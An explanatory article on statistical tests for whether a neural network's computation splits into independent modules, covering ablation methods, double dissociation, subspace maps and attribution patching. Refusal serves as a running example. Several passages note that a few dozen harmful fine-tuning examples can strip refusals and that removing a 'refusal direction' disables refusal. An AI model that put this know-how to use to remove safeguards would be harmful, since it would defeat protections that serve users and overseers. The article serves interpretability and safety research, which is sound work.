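# Statistical tests for whether a neural network's computation splits into independent modules

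## What it means for a network to be made of independent modules

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between them until the network performs its task well, but nobody assigns functions to the units. The developers of a language model therefore do not know in advance whether two of its abilities, such as refusing dangerous requests and solving equations, use the same parts of the network or different ones. A network is modular, roughly, if its parts divide into groups, called modules, that each carry out one function, so that changing one module leaves the others working as before. Researchers use statistical tests to find out whether a network divides in this way and how confident they can be in the answer.

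Programmers build ordinary software from components with defined interfaces, so an engineer can reason about one component without reading the rest. Neural networks also have visible divisions, such as layers, but Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that cutting a network along those divisions does not guarantee anything about what the pieces do. They call such a cut structural, and call a decomposition "semantic" only if it preserves the network's behaviour.

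Psychologists have used "module" in more than one sense to describe parts of the mind. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's demanding definition, in which modules are innate, fast, automatic and closed off from whatever else a person knows. The psychologist Saul Sternberg required only that one process can be modified separately from another. The tests for networks need only Sternberg's weaker definition.

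### Components and ablation

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), a bank of neurons that transforms each position's vector separately. Every head and block reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, write the stream after layer L as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

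h = h₀ + Σₖ (attentionₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1, …, L

Here h₀ encodes the input. The formula makes networks look more separable than they are. The outputs are summed in the stream, but each head or block computes its output from what earlier layers have added, so removing an early term also changes the later ones. A behaviour therefore need not be a sum of independent contributions.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can disable or edit on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. It can also be a subspace, a set of directions in the space of the network's activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input). Subspaces matter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*,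 Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of the tasks by disabling groups of neurons. In one type of network, this failed to separate them, with an index of selective damage of 0.00. When they rotated the same network's activation space and disabled subspaces instead, the index rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47.

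Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. They run the rest of the network as usual and compare its behaviour with and without the replacement. A circuit is a subnetwork claimed to carry out one task by itself. A sparse feature is a direction in activation space, learned by a sparse autoencoder or similar tool, that is active on few inputs.

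### Why safety work cares

If a model's refusal of harmful requests had its own module, developers could monitor that module while the model runs or protect it while they train the model on something new. They could also remove a dangerous ability that was separated in the same way and keep the useful abilities.

Monitoring depends least on modularity. Google DeepMind already runs probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in deployed versions of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe works if the relevant information is readable at one layer, whether or not the network is modular. Separability would support the stronger inference that a behaviour is absent when its module is inactive. Without separability, other parts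 of the network may produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception, and concludes too much from that.

Developers routinely fine-tune a finished model (train it further on new material), and a few dozen harmful examples in that material can remove its refusals. Several methods try to protect the parts of the model responsible for refusal. *NeST* (2026) describes a way to strengthen refusal by updating only selected "safety neurons", while *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method meant to preserve refusal as the model learns new tasks. Locating a behaviour may not be enough to protect it, however. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the layers where they had located refusal and found that this helped against slight accidental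 contamination but not against harmful fine-tuning in general.

Some researchers who want to remove knowledge from a network build modules into it instead of looking for them after training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small extra blocks to a transformer, one for each restricted subject, and steer what the network learns from virology papers, for example, towards the virology block. A developer can later switch that block off for users who don't need it. In a model with 800 million parameters, this removed the targeted knowledge about as well as never training on the restricted texts. The separation is still a matter of degree, because about half of the restricted batches also update the shared parameters, a setting that trades isolation for competence. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that reserves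 a subset of parameters for the dangerous subject. Most models have no such blocks, so researchers have to test whether their computation is separable.

### Four claims that share a word

The claim that a network is modular can mean at least four things. Suppose group A of a network's components is thought to be responsible for behaviour 1, and group B for behaviour 2. Let a = 1 when group A is working and a = 0 when it is ablated, and define b the same way for group B. The scores on the two behaviours are then s₁(a, b) and s₂(a, b).

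One meaning concerns the wiring alone: connections are denser inside the groups than between them. The usual measure is

Q = (1/M) Σ (Wᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), summed over pairs i, j in the same group

where M is the number of connections, Wᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron i connects to neuron j and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance of that connection if someone rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections. With two equal groups, Q can reach 1/2 at most.

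A high Q need not mean that the groups do different things. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested networks built from two halves of 100 neurons. Each half received one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each half needed to pass the other only its own digit's parity, so the task left plenty of room for specialisation. For this design Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist. At Q = 0.35, when about 18% of these connections existed, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the paper's three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% remained. The follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), also finds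 that modular wiring does not in general guarantee specialised function. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) objects to defining modules by clustered neurons, because two functions can use different weights while passing through the same neurons, which then do little more than carry signals for both.

The claim that safety plans usually need is about behaviour: each behaviour depends only on its own group.

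s₁(a, b) = f(a) and s₂(a, b) = g(b)

If modules A and B are independent, and A produces behaviour 1 while B produces behaviour 2, then ablating B leaves behaviour 1 unchanged and ablating A leaves behaviour 2 unchanged. A cross-effect is any change in one behaviour when a researcher ablates the components assigned to the other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure it as the drop in accuracy on one task after they set another task's circuit to zero.

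Additive separability is weaker. Both groups may contribute to a behaviour, provided that their contributions simply add:

s₁(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

If a behaviour's score is additive, ablating both groups lowers it by the sum of the drops from ablating each group alone. Any difference from that sum is an interaction. A behaviour that depends only on its own group is always additive, because ablating the other group doesn't change its score. But an additive score can still depend on both groups. For example, suppose behaviour 1 belongs to group A and has the score s₁ = 10 + 50a + 35b, where a and b are 1 when groups A and B are intact and 0 when they are ablated. This score is additive, but ablating group B still lowers it by 35 points.

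Finally, modules may work in a chain, with B taking A's output as its input. Psychologists have long looked for such stages by timing people. In the Stroop task, a person names the colour in which a word is printed, and the word may name a different colour. Washed-out ink and a conflicting word each slow the answer, and in one set of experiments the two delays added up almost exactly. Two successive stages would produce this result if the ink slowed only one stage and the word slowed only the other. But Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, argues that additivity supports the hypothesis of stages but does not imply it, since other arrangements predict the same sums. All the alternatives he knew of still involved distinct processes that can be modified separately. The choice of measure also matters. The durations of successive stages add, but their success rates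 do not, because a failure at either stage spoils the result.

Two toy networks are enough to show that none of the four claims implies all the others.

In the first, group A recognises harmful requests and group B writes a refusal when it receives A's signal. Each group is densely connected internally, and a single connection runs from A to B, so the connections are clustered, with Q close to its maximum, and the modules form a chain. But refusal, which is B's function, follows s₂ = 10 + 85ab, so the model refuses 95% of harmful requests when both groups work and 10% otherwise. Ablating A therefore has a cross-effect of 85 points. Additivity also fails, because ablating both groups lowers the refusal rate by 85 points, the same as ablating either one alone, while the two separate effects add up to 170.

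The second network has six neurons, u₁, u₂, u₃ in group A and v₁, v₂, v₃ in group B. The first two neurons of A both carry the same input x, and the first two of B both carry y. The last neuron of each group listens to both groups:

u₃ = u₁ + u₂ + v₁ − v₂ = 2x

v₃ = v₁ + v₂ + u₁ − u₂ = 2y

Behaviour 1 is the value of u₃ and behaviour 2 is the value of v₃. Half of the eight connections run between the groups, as many as chance predicts, so Q = 0. There is also no chain, because whatever one group sends the other cancels out. But v₃ is still 2y when all of A is set to zero, and u₃ is still 2x when all of B is set to zero. Each behaviour therefore depends only on its own group, and both scores are additive. This result holds only for whole groups. If u₂ alone is set to zero, the signals no longer cancel and v₃ becomes 2y + x, which is a cross-effect.

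### A worked example: refusal and mathematics

This example uses invented numbers. Someone has assigned group A in a model to refusing harmful requests and group B to mathematics, and has measured both behaviours with every combination of the groups on and off.

| Condition | Refusal rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95 | 80 |
| Group A off | 10 | 79 |
| Group B off | 94 | 30 |
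| Both off | 9 | 29 |

Ablating group A lowers refusal by 85 points and maths accuracy by 1 point. Ablating group B lowers maths accuracy by 50 points and refusal by 1 point. Each ablation harms one behaviour and largely spares the other. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is the classic evidence for separate modules, though it can be disputed.

The last row, with both groups off, is needed to calculate the interactions. Refusal falls by 86 points, which is the sum of the separate losses, 85 and 1. Maths falls by 51 points, the sum of 1 and 50. Both interactions are therefore zero. According to these figures, the scores are additive and each behaviour depends almost entirely on its own group. The table does not show how the groups are wired.

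A researcher can use a hypothesis test to judge whether a 1-point cross-effect is real or an accident of the prompts. The null hypothesis here is that ablating B makes no difference to refusal. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and by convention many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. Suppose the refusal rates come from 200 harmful prompts, and ablating B changed the outcome on six of them: four refusals disappeared and two new ones appeared. If the ablation has no systematic effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, and six coin tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. So p = 0.69, and the drop could easily be chance. For group A, with 170 changes all in the same direction, p is below 10⁻⁵⁰. A large p-value does not show that the effect is zero. With 20,000 prompts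 and the same proportions, 400 refusals would disappear and 200 would appear, and the same 1-point drop would have a p-value below one in a trillion.

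## Stating the claim so that a result could refute it

"Refusal is modular" is too loose to test. If ablating the supposed refusal neurons also damages mathematics, a defender of the claim can reply that someone picked the wrong neurons, used too crude an ablation, or is worrying about a trivial loss. A testable version rules these replies out before anyone measures anything. Here is one, with invented numbers:

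*Take the 500 neurons whose ablation lowers refusal most on one set of harmful prompts. Setting them to their average values lowers the refusal rate on new harmful prompts by at least 50 points and changes accuracy on new maths questions by less than 2 points. The 500 neurons chosen in the same way for mathematics show the reverse pattern.*

A 6-point drop in maths would refute this statement. It would not refute a similar statement about other neurons or about subspaces, because each statement covers only one set of choices. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats any division of a network into modular features as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify.

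| Choice | In the example | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Neurons | Heads, layers, subspaces, sparse features |
| Groups | The 500 with the largest effect on each behaviour | Groups by activity, by connections, or from a learned map |
| Ablation | Average value | Zero, value on a contrasting input, projection |
| Inputs | Harmful prompts and maths questions | Harmless prompts that look harmful, other subjects |
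| Outcome | Refusal rate, accuracy | Log-odds margin |
| Largest side effect counted as none | 2 points | Any figure fixed beforehand |

Han, Andreas and colleagues made nearly all of these choices explicit in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced their activations with the values from a slightly altered problem that has a different answer. This ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Whether 2.5% counts as "no effect" depends on the last row of the table. With a limit of 3%, the average would pass, but the physical reasoning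 neurons would fail because ablating them lowered accuracy in other domains by 4.1%.

### Components and groups

Coarse components are few enough for a researcher to test them all, but those tests can miss a separation. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, where the domains used largely different neurons. Ablating whole layers would have damaged all four domains at once. Testing finer components avoids this problem but requires a much larger search, a trade-off that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes. A researcher can ablate a thousand neurons one at a time, but those neurons form about 10³⁰¹ possible groups, too many to test.

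Researchers should also specify exactly what kind of object the claim concerns. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things called "features". "Circuit" is ambiguous too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared testing a circuit with only the connections that the search had selected and testing it with every outgoing connection of the selected components. The second method raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

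To form groups, a researcher can look for neurons that are active during a behaviour or for neurons that affect it. Activity is cheap to record but can mislead. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a test of neurons that respond mainly to one language, in which ablating them had almost no language-specific effect. Han and colleagues estimated effects instead, with attribution patching:

estimated effect of a neuron ≈ (activation on the altered input − activation on the original) × gradient

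The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with a neuron's activation. It gives an estimate of every neuron's effect at once, but it assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, so the selected groups still need to be tested by actually ablating them.

### Choosing on one set of prompts, testing on another

Suppose a researcher has twenty candidate groups for refusal, and ablating any of them truly lowers maths accuracy by 3 points. On 200 questions the measured drop varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if 6% of answers change. If these errors are independent across groups, the smallest of the twenty measured drops will be around zero on average. A researcher who picks that group and reports its score on the same 200 questions will seem to have found a module with no side effects. On new questions, ablating the same group would lower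 accuracy by about 3 points on average.

The error gets worse with more candidates. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a simulation of 160 samples in two classes, with 20,000 features of pure noise. Selecting features on all the data and then testing a classifier on part of it gave 91% accuracy, while selecting on the training part alone gave 45–56%, which is chance. Reusing data does not always invalidate a test. It does so when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion even if there is no real effect, a condition quoted in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. Picking a group for its small side effect and then reporting that side effect clearly meets this condition.

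A random split may make the test too easy, because both halves can share topics and phrasing. For a stricter test of refusal, a researcher could choose the neurons using requests about weapons, for example, and test them on requests about fraud. If there is too little data to split, the researcher can repeat the entire selection on data with exchanged labels to see how good the best group looks by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses such a test and notes that passing it does not mean the selected set is unique.

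The choice of prompts also affects which components a search finds. Makou and colleagues gave models a simple copying task and varied only how common the copied tokens were. Their search returned visibly different circuits for common and rare tokens, yet the connections shared by most of these circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. So if harmful prompts about malware and about weapons yield different "refusal neurons", the difference alone is weak evidence for two refusal modules. To test for two modules, a researcher would have to ablate each group of neurons on both kinds of prompt.

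### What replaces the component

Zero ablation needs no reference data, but Li and Subramani point out that zero is not necessarily a neutral value. A neuron whose activation is always near 5 carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero changes the input to every later layer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is the harsher method in a transformer. Zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones downstream, which then looks like a cross-effect.

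Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the activation and removes what varies with the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. It also proposes a variant that searches for the constant that damages the model least. This variant suits a claim that a component is unnecessary, because it limits the damage caused by the replacement value itself. An average can still be a state that no input produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses this among other objections, but still uses mean ablation.

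Taking the replacement value from a contrasting input allows a narrower test. If the original prompt is "How do I make a bomb?" and the contrasting prompt is "How do I make a cake?", the replacement removes what distinguishes the two and keeps what they share, such as being requests for instructions. The choice of contrasting input therefore determines what is tested, and a poor choice can leave the relevant difference in place.

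For a direction in activation space, the usual ablation is projection. If h is the activation and v a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·v)v

sets the activation along v to zero and leaves the perpendicular part alone. The objection to zero applies here too. With μ as the average activation, h − ((h − μ)·v)v sets the activation along v to its mean instead.

Han and colleagues got similar results with all three replacement values, but the choice mattered a great deal in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses contrasting inputs to ablate everything outside a circuit. When it used means instead, circuits for one code-documentation task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. A careful researcher states which ablation decides the verdict and reports results for at least one other. Any ablation can also push a network into states it never normally enters.

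### The outcome and the largest tolerable side effect

A refusal rate has an obvious practical meaning, but it can miss partial damage. The log-odds margin, log p(refusal) − log p(compliance), is more sensitive. If refusal and compliance are the only two responses, an ablation that lowers the margin from 6 to 2 reduces the probability of refusing from 99.8% to 88%, but a model that always gives its most likely response would still refuse every time. The margin is therefore better for detecting a weak dependence, and the rate is better for judging whether users would notice it. The choice of scale can also create or remove interactions between groups.

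The choice of test for abilities that should stay unharmed matters as much. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after removing a refusal direction from six models. Accuracy changed by less than a point in five of them and fell by 2.1 points in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction generally lowered scores on harder tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The two studies used different models and directions, so the comparison is loose, but a claim that removing a direction "spares general ability" should name the test, preferably a demanding one.

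Those MMLU figures also show how the choice of limit affects the result. Ignoring sampling error, the refusal direction fails in one of six models with a limit of 1 point and passes in all six with a limit of 3. Removing a random direction moved the scores by at most 0.6 points, which gives a rough idea of how large a meaningless change can be. The limit should depend on the intended use, in this case how much mathematical performance a developer would give up to edit refusal freely. Anyone who sets it after seeing the results can classify almost any network as modular. Showing that an effect lies within the limit requires a separate calculation that also allows for sampling error.

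### Choosing the coordinates

The first section mentioned that Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks in subspaces of a small recurrent network but not in its neurons. Their method makes the choice of coordinates explicit. Let h be the list of D activations in a layer. A matrix Q converts it into new coordinates, z = Qh, which fall into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and a remainder. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert back:

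h′ = Q⁻¹ S Q h

where S is a diagonal matrix with 0 for the coordinates of block A and 1 for all others. They allow three families of Q:

- **Permutations** only reorder the coordinates, so each block is a group of neurons.
- **Orthogonal maps**, with QᵀQ = I, rotate the space, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- **Bounded invertible maps** may also stretch and shear it. The condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, must stay below a fixed bound.

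Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible with condition number 1, so each family contains the one before it. The most restricted family that separates two functions describes how the network arranges them.

A rotation may fail to separate two behaviours that a general linear map can separate. For example, suppose a two-neuron layer has activations h = (x + y, y), where behaviour 1 depends on x and behaviour 2 depends on y. The network reads y from the second neuron and computes x as the first neuron minus the second. Removing the direction (1, 0) destroys x and leaves y intact. The only perpendicular direction is (0, 1), and removing it leaves h = (x + y, 0), from which the network computes x + y instead of x. No other rotation does better. The map z = (h₁ − h₂, h₂) = (x, y) separates x and y exactly, and its condition number is only about 2.6.

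For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout from block A could produce the correct answers for task A, and likewise for B. A penalty kept Q within its family. For vision and language models, they used contrastive training, which pulls the coordinates of matching examples together and pushes those of other examples apart. Matching examples were paraphrases for the meaning block, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words for the syntax block.

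They scored the recurrent networks with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

The Δˢᵉˡ terms are the accuracy drops that each ablation is supposed to cause, and the Δᶜᵒˡ terms are the collateral drops on the other task. For the refusal and maths example in the first section, the index is min(0.85, 0.50) − max(0.01, 0.01) = 0.49. But intended drops of 0.80 with collateral drops of 0.31 also give 0.49, so a separate limit on collateral drops is still needed. The index also doesn't account for chance accuracy. If the intact network scores 87% on a two-choice task, ablation can only lower accuracy to about 50%, so the index cannot go much above 0.37.

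The main comparison used two tasks with no shared computation. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks had 256 units, and the researchers tested each ablation on 500 held-out trials per task. In networks with the softplus activation function, every family separated the tasks, with an index between 0.59 and 0.73. The scores in the first section (0.00 for neurons, 0.37 for a rotation, 0.47 for a general linear map) come from networks with the tanh function. The neuron score came from grouping neurons by how much each one's activity varied in each task, and even a learned permutation reached only 0.08. Whether these tanh networks are modular therefore depends on which family the claim allows. A developer could edit a subspace found by the linear map through that map, but could not protect it by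 freezing a group of neurons.

The evidence from language models instead measures what someone can read from each block. The researchers looked up each sentence's nearest neighbours in the two blocks and counted how often the syntax block returned grammatical matches and the meaning block returned paraphrases. In Pythia 410M, the syntax block's relative advantage at finding grammatical matches rose from 0.33 with a permutation to 0.94 with a general map. Nobody ablated a block to see whether the model then wrote ungrammatically or lost the meaning. The same paper gives a reason for caution here, because in recurrent networks that judged either motion or colour, a regression found single directions that predicted each quantity well (R² about 0.77), but ablating them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

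### Whether a flexible map can manufacture modules

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable parameters, and a general linear map has 65,536. A search over that many parameters might find a "refusal subspace" in any network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions and with no restriction on the map, some invertible map matches any algorithm to any network that solves the task. They then trained non-linear maps on randomly initialised language models, which cannot complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With these maps, interventions on the untrained models almost always had the effects the algorithm predicted, even on held-out sentences. The maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, so testing on new data helps only to the extent that the new data differ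 from the training data. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helped, because linear maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

But even a rotation can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units whose activations are (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero. Projecting out the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes these two units, changes the activations to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. The ablation removes the behaviour without changing the third unit, which produces it, because it turns information in the first unit into activity in the second.

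Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether the method creates the modules it finds, and these are convincing against the simplest form of that objection. The same procedure failed to separate tasks that share computation. When DM1 was paired with a version of itself that added a delay or a distracting stimulus, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In ten networks trained on the motion and colour task, learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In a vision model, shuffled labels again gave results near chance, and the method could not separate an image's content from its category, which the content determines.

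The bound on the condition number is a weaker safeguard. In the vision experiments, some maps reached about 10,000, which can turn a tiny difference in activation into a large difference in a coordinate. Separation was also reported at much lower condition numbers. But for the motion and colour networks, neuron groups and rotations both scored close to zero, so the evidence of separation there comes entirely from the most flexible family of maps.

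The index of 0.47 for Anti and DM1 is probably somewhat too high, for two reasons. During training the researchers kept whichever version of the map had the largest intended accuracy drops, and 0.47 matches the highest value they list across all subspace sizes and condition bounds. Still, selection of this kind could hardly raise an index from 0.00 to 0.47. A third set of trials, used only once, after all choices have been made, would show how much the selection matters.

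The dormant-unit problem is harder to dismiss, because shuffled answers cannot expose it. The misleading direction v works only because the first unit really does carry x, so a map trained on shuffled answers would miss it and the control would look reassuring. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make a related objection to control tasks and untrained networks as baselines: both adjust for a whole task or a whole network, not for what happens at one site. They studied methods that learn a direction and copy the activation along it from one input's run into another's. Such a direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does. To first order, if Δ is the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the output, the effect of copying along direction d is

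e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular remainder contributes −0.207. A training objective that rewards large effects will select the halfway direction, even though that direction doesn't isolate anything more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of copying the whole state at the same site and reporting the learned effect as a ratio to it. They advise against treating a ratio above one as stronger evidence. If copying the whole state has no effect, a learned effect there is no evidence that the network uses the site. For refusal, this would mean copying a layer's entire state from a harmless prompt into a harmful one before crediting any subspace of that layer. This comparison covers only the size of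 the effect, so the three-unit example would pass it, since copying along v has exactly the same effect as copying everything. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* provides a further check that catches this case, which is to remove the part of v that cannot influence the output and copy along what is left. In the example, removing the first unit leaves only the second, which is zero on every input, so the effect vanishes.

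## Testing by disabling one part at a time

A researcher who has fixed the groups, the ablation and the limit can ablate each group in turn and measure every behaviour each time. The results fill a matrix of effects, with one row for each ablated group and one column for each behaviour. Each entry is a drop in score:

M(i, j) = intact score on behaviour j − score on behaviour j with group i ablated

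The matrix below extends the invented refusal and maths example by adding a third behaviour (writing grammatical sentences) and groups of neurons chosen at random. The diagonal entries show how much each group matters for its own behaviour, and the other entries show cross-effects.

| Group ablated | Drop in refusal (points) | Drop in maths | Drop in grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 85 | 1 | 0 |
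| Maths | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Grammar | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| Random (average of 200 groups) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Refusal and maths look independent of each other, but both depend on the grammar group. The dependence is one-way, because ablating the other two groups hardly affects grammar. Averages would hide this pattern, because the diagonal entries average 65 points and the cross-effects about 13, which suggests a fairly modular network.

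Ablating the random groups provides an estimate of how much harm ablating any group of that size would do. The random groups should have the same number of neurons as the tested groups, drawn from the same layers, since a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one. Here, ablating random groups lowers the maths score by 2 points, so the 1-point drop from ablating the refusal group is not evidence of a special link between refusal and maths. If many of the randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive, the comparison understates general damage, so it helps to match the groups on average activation as well.

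### Masks and pruning

Csordás and colleagues filled in small matrices of this kind using individual weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then used one task alone to train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. A penalty favors removing weights the task does not need. The surviving weights are enough for the task. To test whether the task depends on them exclusively, the researchers inverted the mask, removing those weights and restoring the rest, and tested every task again.

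In one experiment, networks were trained to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it twice. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy from 100% to 2% and left the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum left the first at 99% and the second at 2%. The two groups of weights were almost completely separate, even though both perform addition. A clean separation therefore shows that a researcher can change one part without affecting the other, but it doesn't show that the network divides its work by kind of function. Separate inputs and outputs were enough to produce the separation here. When networks had to add or multiply the same inputs, the two tasks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle.

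In an early pruning experiment on Meta's OPT and Galactica language models, a researcher tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text. The researcher repeatedly ranked the remaining MLP neurons by how much more often they were active on code than on other text, then deleted the top ones. On a scale where 0% means that both abilities decline together and 100% means complete separation, larger models reached roughly 65–75% and smaller ones 45–65%. Separating Python from other code was much harder, at 20–35% even in the larger models. Attention heads seemed less specialised than MLP neurons.

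### Attribution patching

These networks were small enough to train masks or prune repeatedly. The models Han and colleagues studied each had between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, and measuring each neuron's effect directly would take a separate run for every neuron on every problem. The attribution patching formula in the previous section needs only two runs per problem, one original and one altered, plus a backward pass to compute the gradients.

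For example, "The keys on the table …" should continue with "are", and the altered version, "The key on the table …", should continue with "is". Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2 (the gradient). The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores at or near zero if it detects plurals without influencing the verb, because its gradient is near zero, or if it influences the verb but is equally active on both sentences, because the difference in activation is zero.

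The estimate goes wrong when an effect levels off. If the preference rises with a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays flat beyond that, an activation of 3 has a gradient of zero and so a score of zero, although setting it to 0 would lower the preference by a full unit.

### Four domains in six language models

Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks, counting only neurons that supported the correct answer. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

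Since the sets are equal in size, these figures mean that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. Most of a task's top neurons are not shared even within its domain, so each domain looks more like a family of related sets than one fixed module. The domains are also related to each other, since their overlap of 3.0% is about sixty times the 0.05% expected from two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons.

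To build the matrix of effects, the researchers ablated each task's neurons and measured accuracy on the 45 other tasks. They left out the diagonal because lower accuracy on the task used to select the neurons would prove little. Even the within-domain figures therefore come from tasks that weren't used to choose the neurons.

| Domain (number of tasks) | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop elsewhere when this domain's neurons are ablated | Drop here when other domains' neurons are ablated |
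|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall drops, 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, are averages over pairs of tasks. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, so it largely determines the within-domain average. Weighting each domain equally lowers that average to about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15 in the two directions). But the overall contrast appeared in every model, with drops of 18 to 26 points within domains and 2 to 4 across them.

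To check whether the tasks would produce this pattern whatever the model does with them, Han and colleagues applied the overlap analysis to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Overlap was still 2.7 times higher within domains than across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. Their standardised effect size was 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for every large model, so they overstate the difference when they call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker. The comparison still suggests that the division among kinds of reasoning depends on being able to reason. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the large models, so an early training checkpoint of one of them would be a closer control.

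### What a 0.1% cut can hide

The next table shows how the overlaps and accuracy drops changed with the number of neurons selected. The overlaps are averages over all six models, but the accuracy drops are from Qwen2.5-32B alone. The chance column gives the overlap expected between random selections from all MLP neurons.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within / across domains (%) | Overlap by chance (%) | Accuracy drop within / across domains (points) |
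|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 / 2.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 / 3.0 | 0.05 | 18.3 / 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 / 4.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 / 6.2 |
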